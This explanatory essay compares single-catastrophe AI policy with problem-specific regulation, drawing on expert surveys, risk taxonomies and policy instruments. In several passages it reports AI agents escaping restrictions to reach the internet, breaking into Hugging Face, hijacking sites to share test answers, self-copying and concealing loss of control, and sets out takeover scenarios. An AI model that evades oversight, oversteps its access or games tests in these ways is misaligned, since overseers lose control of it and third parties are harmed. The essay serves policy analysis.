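# Should AI policy be built around one catastrophic scenario or around specific problems?

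## The dispute and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause many kinds of harm, from biased hiring decisions to, on some forecasts, human extinction. Some researchers and officials want separate rules for each harm. Others want policymakers to put preventing the worst outcome first, usually humanity losing control of AI, and to shape the law around that goal. Both approaches made news in the same week of September 2026. On 2 September, all members of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), a non-binding text that favours existing sector rules and reserves new ones for gaps. The next day, the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, announced a bill to outlaw superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI development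 until a new federal agency has safety rules in place.

### Terms

*Nightmare-scenario framing* presents AI policy as mainly a matter of preventing one catastrophic outcome, usually humanity losing control of AI. Sanders used this framing when he asked whether people want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control", as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. "Nightmare" is a word critics use. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, warned against letting "Hollywood nightmare scenarios" distract people from more immediate concerns, but also advised against dismissing such scenarios out of hand.

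A *policy instrument* is a tool of government, such as liability, licensing, disclosure duties (for example, a legal duty to report AI accidents), testing, export controls, bans or public spending. Under *single-threat regulation*, lawmakers choose the scope, triggers and tools of their rules to prevent one catastrophic outcome, as with a ban on superintelligence. Under *problem-specific regulation*, they design separate rules for each identified harm and often leave enforcement to the body that already oversees the field, as when a financial regulator requires trading models to resist manipulation.

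*Superintelligence* usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, also applies the term to systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An AI that seized power and kept it forever would count, even if nobody died. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of very large harm that need not be permanent, and each law sets its own threshold. An engineered virus that killed tens of millions of people would be a catastrophe, but humanity could still recover.

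*Loss of control* means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse, for example by copying themselves across the internet faster than anyone can delete them. Sanders's office points to a milder episode from July 2026, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI reached the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this, but it did discover it, so the episode is a warning sign that falls short of the definition. *Misuse* means a person or group deliberately using AI to cause harm, such as a terrorist using a model to design a virus.

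"Existential" and "catastrophic" describe how bad an outcome is, while "loss of control" and "misuse" describe how it comes about, and the cause does not determine the severity. A terrorist's virus, which is a case of misuse, could in principle end the human species. Just Security's *Weighing the Risks*, another essay from 2023, gives an example of uncontrolled AI in which a badly tuned financial model ruins an economy, which would be terrible but survivable. A law against loss of control may therefore fail to address some catastrophes.

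### The argument for separate rules

The case for regulating problem by problem runs as follows.

- P1: AI risks differ in cause, actor, evidence and reversibility.
- P2: An instrument that suits one risk does little about another, or worsens it.
- P3: Policymakers who plan around one scenario pick tools for that scenario and neglect the rest.
- Conclusion: Governments should regulate problem by problem.

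Comparing two harms illustrates P1. When a hiring tool marks down qualified women, the cause is a faulty product, the vendor and employer can be identified, an auditor can measure the error, and the employer can reopen the decision. When somebody uses AI to make a virus, the harm is intentional, the culprit may be unknown, most of the advance evidence comes from tests, and nobody can recall the virus. An essay in Just Security concluded from such differences that different parties are best placed to act on different risks. Governments already have tools for privacy and bias. They cannot plan in detail for new problems such as mass automation, because a scheme to retrain truck drivers helps little if artists lose their work first. For uncontrollable systems, the essay relied mainly on private safety research and careful control of new models, with governments funding research and regulating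 the models.

The research literature is just as varied. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar's review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety, covering work up to November 2023. Very few of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested concrete fixes. The count is good evidence that researchers treat AI safety as many engineering problems, but it is little evidence of how large each risk is, since researchers may have written few papers about a grave danger.

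The first half of P2 is easy to defend, because a ban on superintelligence would leave the hiring tool on sale. The second half is more contentious. Schneier on Security argued that the rules AI companies promote as protection against criminals and terrorists would be expensive to comply with, and would probably shield the leading companies from start-ups. For anyone worried about corporate power, such rules would make the problem worse.

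P3 is a claim about how people behave. Kasirzadeh suggests that a focus on extinction could sideline the engineers who are repairing today's brittle systems, persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and make practical lawmakers wary of what sounds like science fiction. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, argues that people who blindly believe the extinction warnings will miss real risks of economic and social upheaval. Both are versions of the *distraction claim*, that attention to extinction reduces attention to harms AI causes now. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, objected to a *Nature* editorial that made this claim. He replied, in the University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves*, that the existential risk is real and "not just science fiction".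 His reply answers the suggestion that the danger is imaginary, but it doesn't settle whether talking about the danger draws attention away from other problems.

P1 and P2 alone show only that governments need several instruments. A ban on superintelligence could be one of them, alongside audits of hiring tools and controls on dangerous biology. Only P3 gives a reason not to organise policy around the catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's conclusion is fairly modest: policymakers should keep low-probability catastrophes "on the radar", but should not treat extinction by superintelligence as the only or most urgent cause for AI policy. Part of this position's appeal is that legislators need not settle how likely extinction is. Kasirzadeh observes that societies may never agree on that number but can still agree that autonomous vehicles should obey speed limits.

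### The argument for leading with the catastrophe

The counterargument also has three premises.

- Q1: One outcome is far worse than the others, and nobody can undo it.
- Q2: Political attention is scarce and answers to vivid threats.
- Q3: A list of separate problems will not produce action on that outcome in time.
- Conclusion: Policy should lead with the catastrophe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher quoted by Just Security, holds the starkest form of Q1, that without proper precautions "literally everyone on Earth will die". In 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a milder, one-sentence version. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), they called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not say where that risk ranks against AI's other harms.

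Q1 covers how bad the outcome is but not how likely it is. The argument also depends on the chance being too large to ignore, and estimates of that chance differ widely. Noema's 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* called extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer whom Cappelletti quotes, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

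Q2 rests on the *mobilisation claim*, that a catastrophic scenario wins attention, money and laws that a list of separate problems would not. Some sceptics grant part of it. The Noema essay conceded that discussion of rogue superintelligence draws policymakers and the public to AI safety, but added that such an emotive issue may backfire. Kasirzadeh also accepts that focus has value, until it crowds out other research or erodes public trust. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces the surge of alarm in September 2026 largely to a researcher's public resignation from the AI company Anthropic. That surge at least fits the premise that vivid warnings get noticed, but it does not show that they also win laws or money.

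Q3 depends on how much time there is. Kasirzadeh answers a related objection, that present-day fixes cannot scale to superintelligence, by pointing to aviation, where early aircraft inspections grew into today's airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. If Q1 is true, nobody will be able to learn from the most important failure, though people may still learn a good deal from smaller ones. There may also not be decades to learn in. Brookings wrote in July 2025 that there was "still plenty of time", because AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even at a technician's level. That evidence is out of date. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who are sceptical of explosive forecasts, report rapid progress on research tasks with checkable answers in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), and they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they also found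 that expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced when given open-ended research. Q3 is therefore harder to dismiss than it was in 2025, but it has not been established.

### Belief, message and law

"Lead with the catastrophe" could be advice about what to say in a speech or what to write in a statute, and Q1 to Q3 more directly support the advice about speeches. The word "framing" obscures this difference because it covers what people believe is likely, what they say in public, and what lawmakers write the law to do. Forecasts and technical arguments are evidence about what is likely, studies of persuasion and attention are evidence about what to say, and the text and effects of actual rules are evidence about how to design the law.

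Hinton's public statements show how widely a person's beliefs about AI risk, public warnings and priorities can differ. Fortune reports Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI takes over, which Hinton called "a wild guess". Hinton told Zhao (2025) that risks from people misusing AI are "more urgent", but said in the same answer that the purpose of speaking out was to warn about superintelligent AI taking control. In an earlier PBS interview, *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, Hinton went through fake news, polarisation and job losses, then turned to takeover as the risk to talk about because many other people already discuss the rest. This helps to explain why Hinton's warnings focus on takeover, and a listener would be wrong to take that focus as a ranking of priorities.

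Neither the belief nor the message shows which laws Hinton would want. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of one of his talks, different AI risks need specific safety measures, which sounds like P1 and P2. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, Hinton sees no chance that people will stop developing AI and puts all hope in making a superintelligence benevolent. He is predicting that development will continue, not objecting to a ban, and someone could share his prediction and still vote for one.

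A person can consistently believe the catastrophe is likely and reject a law built around it, perhaps because they doubt the law would work. ITIF, a US technology-policy think tank, objects in its press release *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026) that a US ban would give China an advantage "without eliminating the underlying risks". ITIF is defending American industry, but someone who put the chance of takeover at one in five could make the same objection, and would have more reason to worry about the risks that remained.

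Another reason is that there may be several catastrophes to prevent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, starts from "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. It then lists separate challenges, including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and races to grab resources in space. It argues that making AI systems do what people intend is only part of the preparation. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, told Canada's parliament that public policy must avoid the catastrophic cases, including machines that turn against humans and the upending of democracies (openparliament.ca).

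In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose a moratorium on AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, defends the bill on the grounds of the economy and democracy as well as the safety of humanity. A voter who finds extinction far-fetched could still support it because of jobs or the environment. In a poll that Cappelletti cites, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier.

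### Who stands where

People's beliefs about extinction therefore don't reliably predict which policies they favour. Scholz, who expects catastrophe, supports the superintelligence ban. So does Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI's safety staff, who thinks superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should play such games. Party doesn't reliably predict policy views either. Sanders attended an AI conference in September alongside the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. Among those who favour focusing on specific problems, MacAskill and Moorhouse take superintelligence very seriously. Franzen, who also stresses dangers other than extinction, fears what some humans will do to others with AI. Schneier on Security was sceptical of the doomsayers and called for stronger limits on corporate power and a publicly run AI project.

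Supporters of problem-specific rules also disagree about how strict the rules should be. Kasirzadeh asks for mandatory testing and a system for reporting incidents. The G20 ministers' preference for existing sector rules came out of a US proposal for lighter regulation, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). A person can favor problem-specific rules because there are many problems to solve, or because this approach seems likely to produce fewer new rules.

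Narayanan and Kapoor have changed the focus of their argument since *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the picture of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Writing with Bommasani in November 2026, they call AI transformative and favour "a broad portfolio of defenses" centred on resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm. They also remark that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics share a worldview with its chief executives. Both groups assume that superintelligence would override the laws, organisations and habits that normally slow a technology down, so the critics concentrate on slowing AI itself. If that assumption is right, sector regulators may have no chance to act once such a system exists, but if institutions set the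 pace, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, regulators have time to work on each problem as AI spreads through their fields.

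## How AI risks differ and what they share

P1 is the claim that AI risks differ in cause, actor, evidence and reversibility. The biased hiring tool and the engineered virus differ in all four, but they are an easy test because they lie at opposite ends of the range. The table below adds three harder cases and compares all five risks on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Biased hiring tools | Chatbots harming minors | AI-assisted fraud | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
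|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | Vendor and employer | The chatbot company | Criminals | A person, group or state | An AI system, after its developer's mistakes |
| Does anyone intend it? | Rarely | No, though the company may intend heavy use | Yes | Yes | No person does |
| When it arises | Training and use | Use, often over months | Use | Use, sometimes long after the model's release | Training, internal use or public use |
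| How visible it is | One applicant sees little; an audit of many decisions can show it | Hidden in private chats until a crisis | Victims often notice, but may not know that AI played a part | Hidden during preparation, obvious in an outbreak | Possibly hidden, if the system conceals it |
| Evidence | Audits and hiring records | Individual cases, often with disputed causes | Reported cases and losses | Tests of models; very few real attacks | Tests, minor incidents and theory |
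| Who bears it | Rejected applicants | Children and families | Victims and banks | Potentially everyone | Potentially everyone |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Often, if someone finds it | Sometimes, but never a death | Sometimes, if a bank recovers the money | No, once a pathogen spreads | No, by definition |

AI risks differ in ways that don't follow a simple pattern. Fraud and biological misuse are both deliberate, but police have plenty of past frauds to learn from, and fraud victims sometimes get their money back. A biased hiring tool and an AI that escapes control are both unintended failures, but the hiring tool denies people jobs, while the loss of control could be permanent.

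Some of the dimensions depend on each other, such as how reversible a harm is and how easily it can be detected. An employer can reopen a biased decision only if somebody discovers the bias, which an applicant with a single rejection letter is unlikely to do. A harm that seems reversible in principle may therefore last for years.

Harm to minors from chatbots is the hardest risk to classify. The company doesn't want children to be harmed, but it may well want them to keep talking, so a chatbot that works as designed can still harm them.

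The five risks differ especially in the quality of the evidence. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks and found that the experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes. Their estimates varied more for misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of its designers or users, than for cybercrime. Estimates for cybercrime can draw on past cases, while misalignment has no such record.

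### What the classifications are for

Researchers have sorted AI risks in dozens of ways, usually with a particular use in mind. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wanted policymakers to consider a wider range of solutions. Most analysts at the time divided AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that this division focuses attention on the last step before the harm, and so on punishing the wrongdoer or repairing the system. They added a structural perspective to examine how incentives and surroundings make harm likely, regardless of who takes the last step.

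In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Reducing the pressure on the engineers might have helped, as might hiring more or better ones.

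AI also influences its surroundings. Suppose AI made it much easier to track missile submarines. A country that feared losing its ability to retaliate might then strike first in a crisis, although no AI system had failed and nobody had misused one.

Structural risk is its own category, but any harm can also be examined for structural causes. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident that also had a structural cause. This matters for P1 because classifying the crash as an accident partly determines how a regulator will respond to it.

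Slattery, Saeri and colleagues wrote *The AI Risk Repository* (2024) to give policymakers, auditors and researchers a common frame of reference. They searched academic databases for existing classifications of AI risk, asked the people who wrote them to suggest more, and checked the works that each one cited and the works that cited it. They copied each risk into a database, chose the existing classification that fitted the risks best, and revised it until it covered them all. The latest published version, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery and colleagues, 2026), contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

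The team needed two taxonomies because some sources list causes, such as "diffusion of responsibility", and others list hazards, such as weapons. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, from discrimination and toxicity to the failures of AI systems, divided into 24 subdomains.

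In the April 2025 version, sources attributed 41% of the risks to AI systems and 39% to humans, and presented 34% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. These even splits fit P1, since no single type of cause dominates the literature. But the team coded each risk as its source presented it, so the percentages reflect what researchers wrote and are weak evidence of how much harm each type of cause does. Others have since used the categories in further work. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a project that matched over 1,000 governance documents to taxonomies of risks, actors and sectors.

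The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by Yoshua Bengio, summarises research on what advanced AI can do and the risks it brings. It groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which correspond roughly to misuse, accidents and structural risks. Saeri and colleagues say the report covers risks ranging from algorithmic bias to catastrophic loss of control.

A government can't use any of these schemes to determine how many separate problems it has. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, points out that one could split disinformation into lies spread on Monday and lies spread on Tuesday, though nobody does because the split is useless. Whether two harms count as one problem or two depends partly on what people plan to do about them, so P1 can't be inferred directly from a taxonomy with 24 headings.

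### More than one catastrophe

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues saw many possible AI catastrophes, whereas the argument for putting one catastrophe first assumes that there is a single one to prioritize. In three rounds between September and November 2025, each expert considered the next five years and divided 100 points among five levels of severity for each risk in their own field. Between rounds, they saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their answers. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

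The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if companies and governments carried on as before. Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, came highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%, the concentration of power at 18% and competition between developers at 16.6%. The margins of error overlap, so the survey doesn't establish which risk is worst. When the researchers asked everyone to name their three greatest concerns, only 26.8% named weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

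These figures are probably too high. Many of the participants work on AI risk, some volunteered, and they rated only the fields they knew, where they may be especially worried. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030, though for a much worse event, with a threshold of 800 million deaths. A defender of Q1 can also fairly object that the survey puts a $100 billion loss on the same level as an existential threat to humanity. The survey shows that experts fear several very large harms, but it can't show how many of those harms could cause human extinction.

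*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The *decisive* hypothesis is that it would come from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources to pursue its own goal. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that smaller disruptions would weaken society over years until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Climate change works similarly, because the damage comes from the total of many emissions that each seem minor.

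Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a "perfect storm" set in 2040:

1. AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life, and personalised propaganda and convincing fakes make rational public debate almost impossible.
2. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens.
3. Surveillance spreads in democracies as well as dictatorships, and people start to censor themselves.
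4. Automation eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% come to own over 70% of the world's wealth.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents.
6. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust official information, which hampers efforts to restore order, and AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail.
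7. Governments are too busy at home to respond together, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

Every element of the first four steps appears on someone's list of separate, non-existential problems. The scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows at most that such a path is possible. Its last step is the weakest, because past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks travel fast, but also that societies can recover from them, so it only partly answers the objection.

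Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a fuller account of how the harms might reinforce each other. Bales sets aside the usual takeover story by assuming that no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and AI agents don't have insatiable goals. In Bales's model, AI causes several distinct harms, their interactions make the total much worse than the sum of the parts, and the result causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe. Bales calls this a *polycrisis*.

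Most of the argument depends on Bales's second claim, that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with all the others. Unemployment and inequality can breed unrest that weakens the state. A run of cyberattacks can use up the money and staff needed elsewhere, much as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities may not notice or care about the damage. If disinformation leaves citizens unable to agree on what is happening, they will struggle to agree on a response.

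From there Bales sees three routes to catastrophe. A few people or states could gain extreme and lasting power. Humans could hand over so many decisions that competing AI systems end up shaping society, with nobody able to change course. Or AI systems could seize control, which would be easier in a society that had already given them a lot of power and lost much of its ability to resist. If Bales is right about this third route, even someone who cares only about preventing takeover has a reason to worry about present harms such as inequality and disinformation.

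Bales deliberately focuses on the interactions that make things worse. Others could help, and Bales mentions that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. The paper therefore argues for taking the polycrisis seriously without settling how likely it is.

*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that these catastrophes call for opposite responses. If so, it matters which one policymakers have in mind. Its author, who has ties to OpenAI and Harvard but writes in a personal capacity, describes several kinds of disaster: terrorists or criminals misuse AI, AI systems escape control, a few people seize power, or authoritarian countries come to dominate. Fear of misuse is a reason for central control, such as restricting the best models to governments and trusted users, while fear of a power grab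 is a reason to spread AI widely, so that courts, journalists and ordinary citizens have it too.

The conflict can also arise between kinds of misuse. The essay's author expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, which is a reason to get good models to hospitals and city governments that can't afford security staff. The author is less sure which side gains more with biological weapons, and supports making models refuse dangerous requests, mainly to allow time for better vaccines, virus detection and screening of DNA orders.

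The author guesses that if things go badly, no single cause will be to blame. In one version of this "hot mess", people blame AI for job losses, and their anger slows the building of data centres. Computing power runs short, and companies reserve it for their richest customers. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic, and the US government panics and withdraws new models from general use. This measure against misuse leaves only the laboratories and the security services with the best systems, which prompts China to begin a secret programme of its own. Each side fears the other, and one of them strikes first.

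Someone connected to a company that sells access to AI has an obvious interest in wide access, and the scenario is a story rather than evidence. But the conflict between control and distribution doesn't depend on the story, and it is only partial. According to the essay, better technical safety and stronger defences would help in most scenarios, and a verified pause in AI development, which would need some central control, could include full research transparency.

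### A common source

The most serious objection to P1 is that risks can harm different people in different ways and still come from a few models, which a few companies build under the same competitive pressure. One general-purpose model could write a fraudster's emails, talk to a teenager every night, explain a laboratory technique and run an agent that escapes its developer's control. P1 has looked strong so far, but the table compares the harms and not where they come from.

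The survey by Saeri and colleagues supports the objection on the question of who the actors are. For nearly all 24 risks, the experts rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible, and they rated governments, regulators and standards bodies about as high. They also considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable to nearly all 24. The question about responsibility combined who ought to act, who is able to act, and who contributes to the harm, so a high score for developers may mean that they are well placed to prevent a fraud that a criminal commits.

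Many sectors also face overlapping risks, according to *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Repository's summary of the same survey. For example, bank and hospital regulators could have to deal separately with leaks of private data from the same model.

Competition is the other shared cause. A developer that holds back a dangerous capability loses business, while everyone benefits, including its rivals. The Uber engineers faced a small version of this problem. The domain taxonomy lists competition between developers and failures of governance among its 24 subdomains, alongside discrimination and fraud. But competition and governance failures are largely causes of other harms, so counting them as separate risks makes the field look more fragmented than it is.

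Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards on the model itself, such as filtering requests or protecting the model from theft, can in principle reduce many risks at once. They add that for the most severe risks, measures by the businesses and people who use the model would come too late or be too small. A government that wrote a separate rule for every harm but none for developers would repeat work and miss the stage at which some harms are easiest to prevent.

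But risks with a common source may still need different remedies. A developer can train a model to refuse to explain how to make a virus more infectious, but it can't sensibly train the model to refuse to write any polite email asking for payment, because honest businesses routinely send them. The harm from a hiring tool depends largely on the employer's own records and on how managers use the scores, and the tool may be a specialised system that no general-purpose developer helped build. The test of P2 covers which instruments suit each of the five risks.

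Other harms come from models that work well. If AI replaces workers or makes a few companies very powerful, no filter will help, and Saeri and colleagues assign such problems to competition policy, labour protections and governance. The experts they surveyed still gave the concentration of power and the growth of inequality and unemployment an 11% chance each of causing catastrophe even if companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. With those efforts, the figure for misalignment fell by about 8 percentage points, to 9%. The experts may have thought misalignment was easier to reduce, or its figure may have fallen further because it started higher. The results are consistent with both explanations, and the survey didn't include a question about which measures would work.

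Control at the source may also weaken over time. The Windows on Theory essay predicts that open models, which anyone can download and run, will keep improving, so blocking dangerous advice will not always be possible.

If fraud, harm to children and biological misuse all involve the same models, that is a reason to regulate those models with all of these harms in mind rather than plan around a single catastrophe. A rule designed only to stop an AI takeover might cover the right companies but omit their duties to teenage users.

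### Gaps between categories

The opposite worry about P1 is that people who take it too literally will divide up the work and miss problems that fall between the parts. Kasirzadeh's paper on existential risk calls this the "risk fragmentation problem". Researchers and companies assess social harms under one framework and catastrophes under another, and seldom connect the two. If a bank regulator counts frauds, an election authority counts fake videos and a security agency counts break-ins, each could report a tolerable number while public trust, which none of them is responsible for, collapses.

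Existing frameworks leave large gaps. Slattery and colleagues found that the average document in the April 2025 version of their database mentioned only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and that none covered more than 19. The neglected topics are more worrying than the low counts, since a specialised framework doesn't need to cover everything. Only 1% of the risks in the database concerned competition between developers, and another 1% concerned the loss of a shared sense of reality. Only 5% of documents discussed the risks of many AI systems interacting. According to Kasirzadeh and Bales, these are the connections through which separate harms would add up.

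Dividing a problem among several bodies can also mean that none of them deals with it. Saeri and colleagues note that when many actors share responsibility, each may add a layer of protection, or each may assume that another is handling the problem.

Catastrophe researchers can leave gaps as well, and some have begun to divide catastrophic risks into narrower types. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes a framework by Chin that treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. A warning system for sudden loss of control might look for an AI copying itself to outside computers. It would miss a gradual loss, in which companies and ministries hand one decision after another to AI, each for a sensible reason.

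Kasirzadeh proposes combining central and distributed oversight. An international regime, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, would monitor the most advanced AI. A network of bodies would watch particular sectors and share what they found, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. This keeps the specialists that P1 recommends and gives them a reason to talk to each other. But Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers have yet to identify reliable early warning signs, so for now such a network could measure fraud, distrust and unemployment without knowing how much of each a society can withstand.

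## Matching policy instruments to problems

P2 is the claim that a policy instrument suited to one risk does little about another, or makes it worse. Whether this is true depends on the conditions each instrument needs. For example, a lawsuit needs a defendant who can be found, so it is a poor defence against an anonymous fraudster overseas.

### What each instrument needs

Liability makes those who cause a harm pay for it. The victim has to show what caused the injury, and the defendant has to be within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators from the Institute for Law & AI, some victims can't afford a lawyer and others lose too little individually to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

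The victim also has to want to sue. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes but said his company would not take legal action for now (Asharq Al-Awsat, *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?*, 2026). Prosecutors face another obstacle because hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, which is hard to prove when an AI agent picked the target (Sokhansanj, *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, 2026).

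Licensing requires a company to get permission before it builds or sells a system. The regulator has to know who the developers are and how to tell which systems are safe enough to approve. Some researchers have proposed licences for training runs above a certain amount of computing power. LawAI explains that this could work because advanced training currently takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which are hard to hide. If developers learn to build dangerous models with far less computing power, the regulator will no longer know whom to license. Testing rules have a similar weakness, because "safe enough" is very hard to define and developers can tune a model to pass a test without making it safer.

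Export controls work best when a few companies control a scarce input. One company, ASML, supplies all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that leading chip factories use. But a limit on chip sales affects medical research as much as weapons research, and it gives other countries a reason to make their own chips.

Disclosure helps only if somebody can act on the information and the duty covers the events that matter. A reporting rule for catastrophes can miss smaller failures that might warn of one. California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, these are incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve deception which materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose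 the Hugging Face attack, or to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May to share test answers. Outside researchers later discovered the hijackings.

A ban needs a definition that courts can apply. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, drew six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law and good legislative practice. A definition should cover everything that needs regulating and nothing else. Ordinary people should be able to understand it and tell clearly and easily whether it applies to a given case. It should still work as technology advances.

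Schuett argues that existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" fail the most important of these requirements because they are vague and include harmless game-playing programs. Schuett expects any definition of human-level general intelligence to be too vague as well, and suggests that lawmakers regulate abilities that could lead to it, such as self-improvement. But Schuett's sample definition of self-improvement, "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance", arguably fits any program that learns from practice. The Sanders-Casar ban may have the same problem, since people will disagree about when a system matches humans across a "broad range" of tasks.

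Public spending on defences requires the least information about a threat. A government can pay for vaccines, better ventilation or software repairs without knowing who will attack or which AI model they will use. LawAI recommends such defences where they are possible, and cites nuclear weapons as a threat for which they aren't.

### Tinbergen's rule

In *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952), the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen showed that a government generally needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets. A central bank that controls only the interest rate can choose a rate that brings inflation to 2% or one that holds the currency at a fixed value, but one rate will rarely do both. In algebra, each target is an equation and each instrument is an unknown, and two equations with one unknown usually have no solution.

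In a hypothetical example, a government restricts access to a powerful AI model, and x measures how strict the restriction is. Restriction keeps the model away from criminals but also concentrates access among fewer people.

- Misuse risk = 10 − x
- Concentration-of-power risk = 2 + x

The government wants each risk to be at most 4. For misuse, 10 − x ≤ 4, so x must be at least 6. For concentration of power, 2 + x ≤ 4, so x can be at most 2. No value of x meets both conditions. The two risks always add up to 12, so the restriction can only reduce one by increasing the other by the same amount.

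Suppose the government has another instrument, such as competition law, that lowers concentration risk by z. That risk becomes 2 + x − z. With x = 6 and z = 4, both risks equal 4.

The result depends on the assumptions. If the government could tolerate a risk of 6 in each case, x = 4 would be enough, because a ceiling is easier to satisfy than an exact target. One instrument may also be enough if it reduces both risks. Better computer security at an AI laboratory, for instance, makes it harder both for criminals to steal a model and for the model to escape. Tinbergen's rule therefore supports P2 where an instrument affects only one of the risks or pushes them in opposite directions, but a government facing many risks doesn't necessarily need many instruments.

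Tinbergen's rule concerns the number of policy instruments, not the number of laws or agencies. One statute can contain several instruments, such as a licence, a reporting duty and a research budget, and ten bills that all restrict access amount to only one. Someone who accepts the rule has a reason not to rely on a single instrument, but could still want a single AI law or regulator.

Tinbergen also assumed that governments know how strongly each instrument works. In 1967, the economist William Brainard showed that when they don't know, they generally do better to spread their effort across several instruments, even for a single target. Nobody knows how much access controls reduce misuse or how well monitoring prevents loss of control. So even someone who wants to prevent only one catastrophe has a reason to use several tools against it.

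### Which instruments fit the five risks

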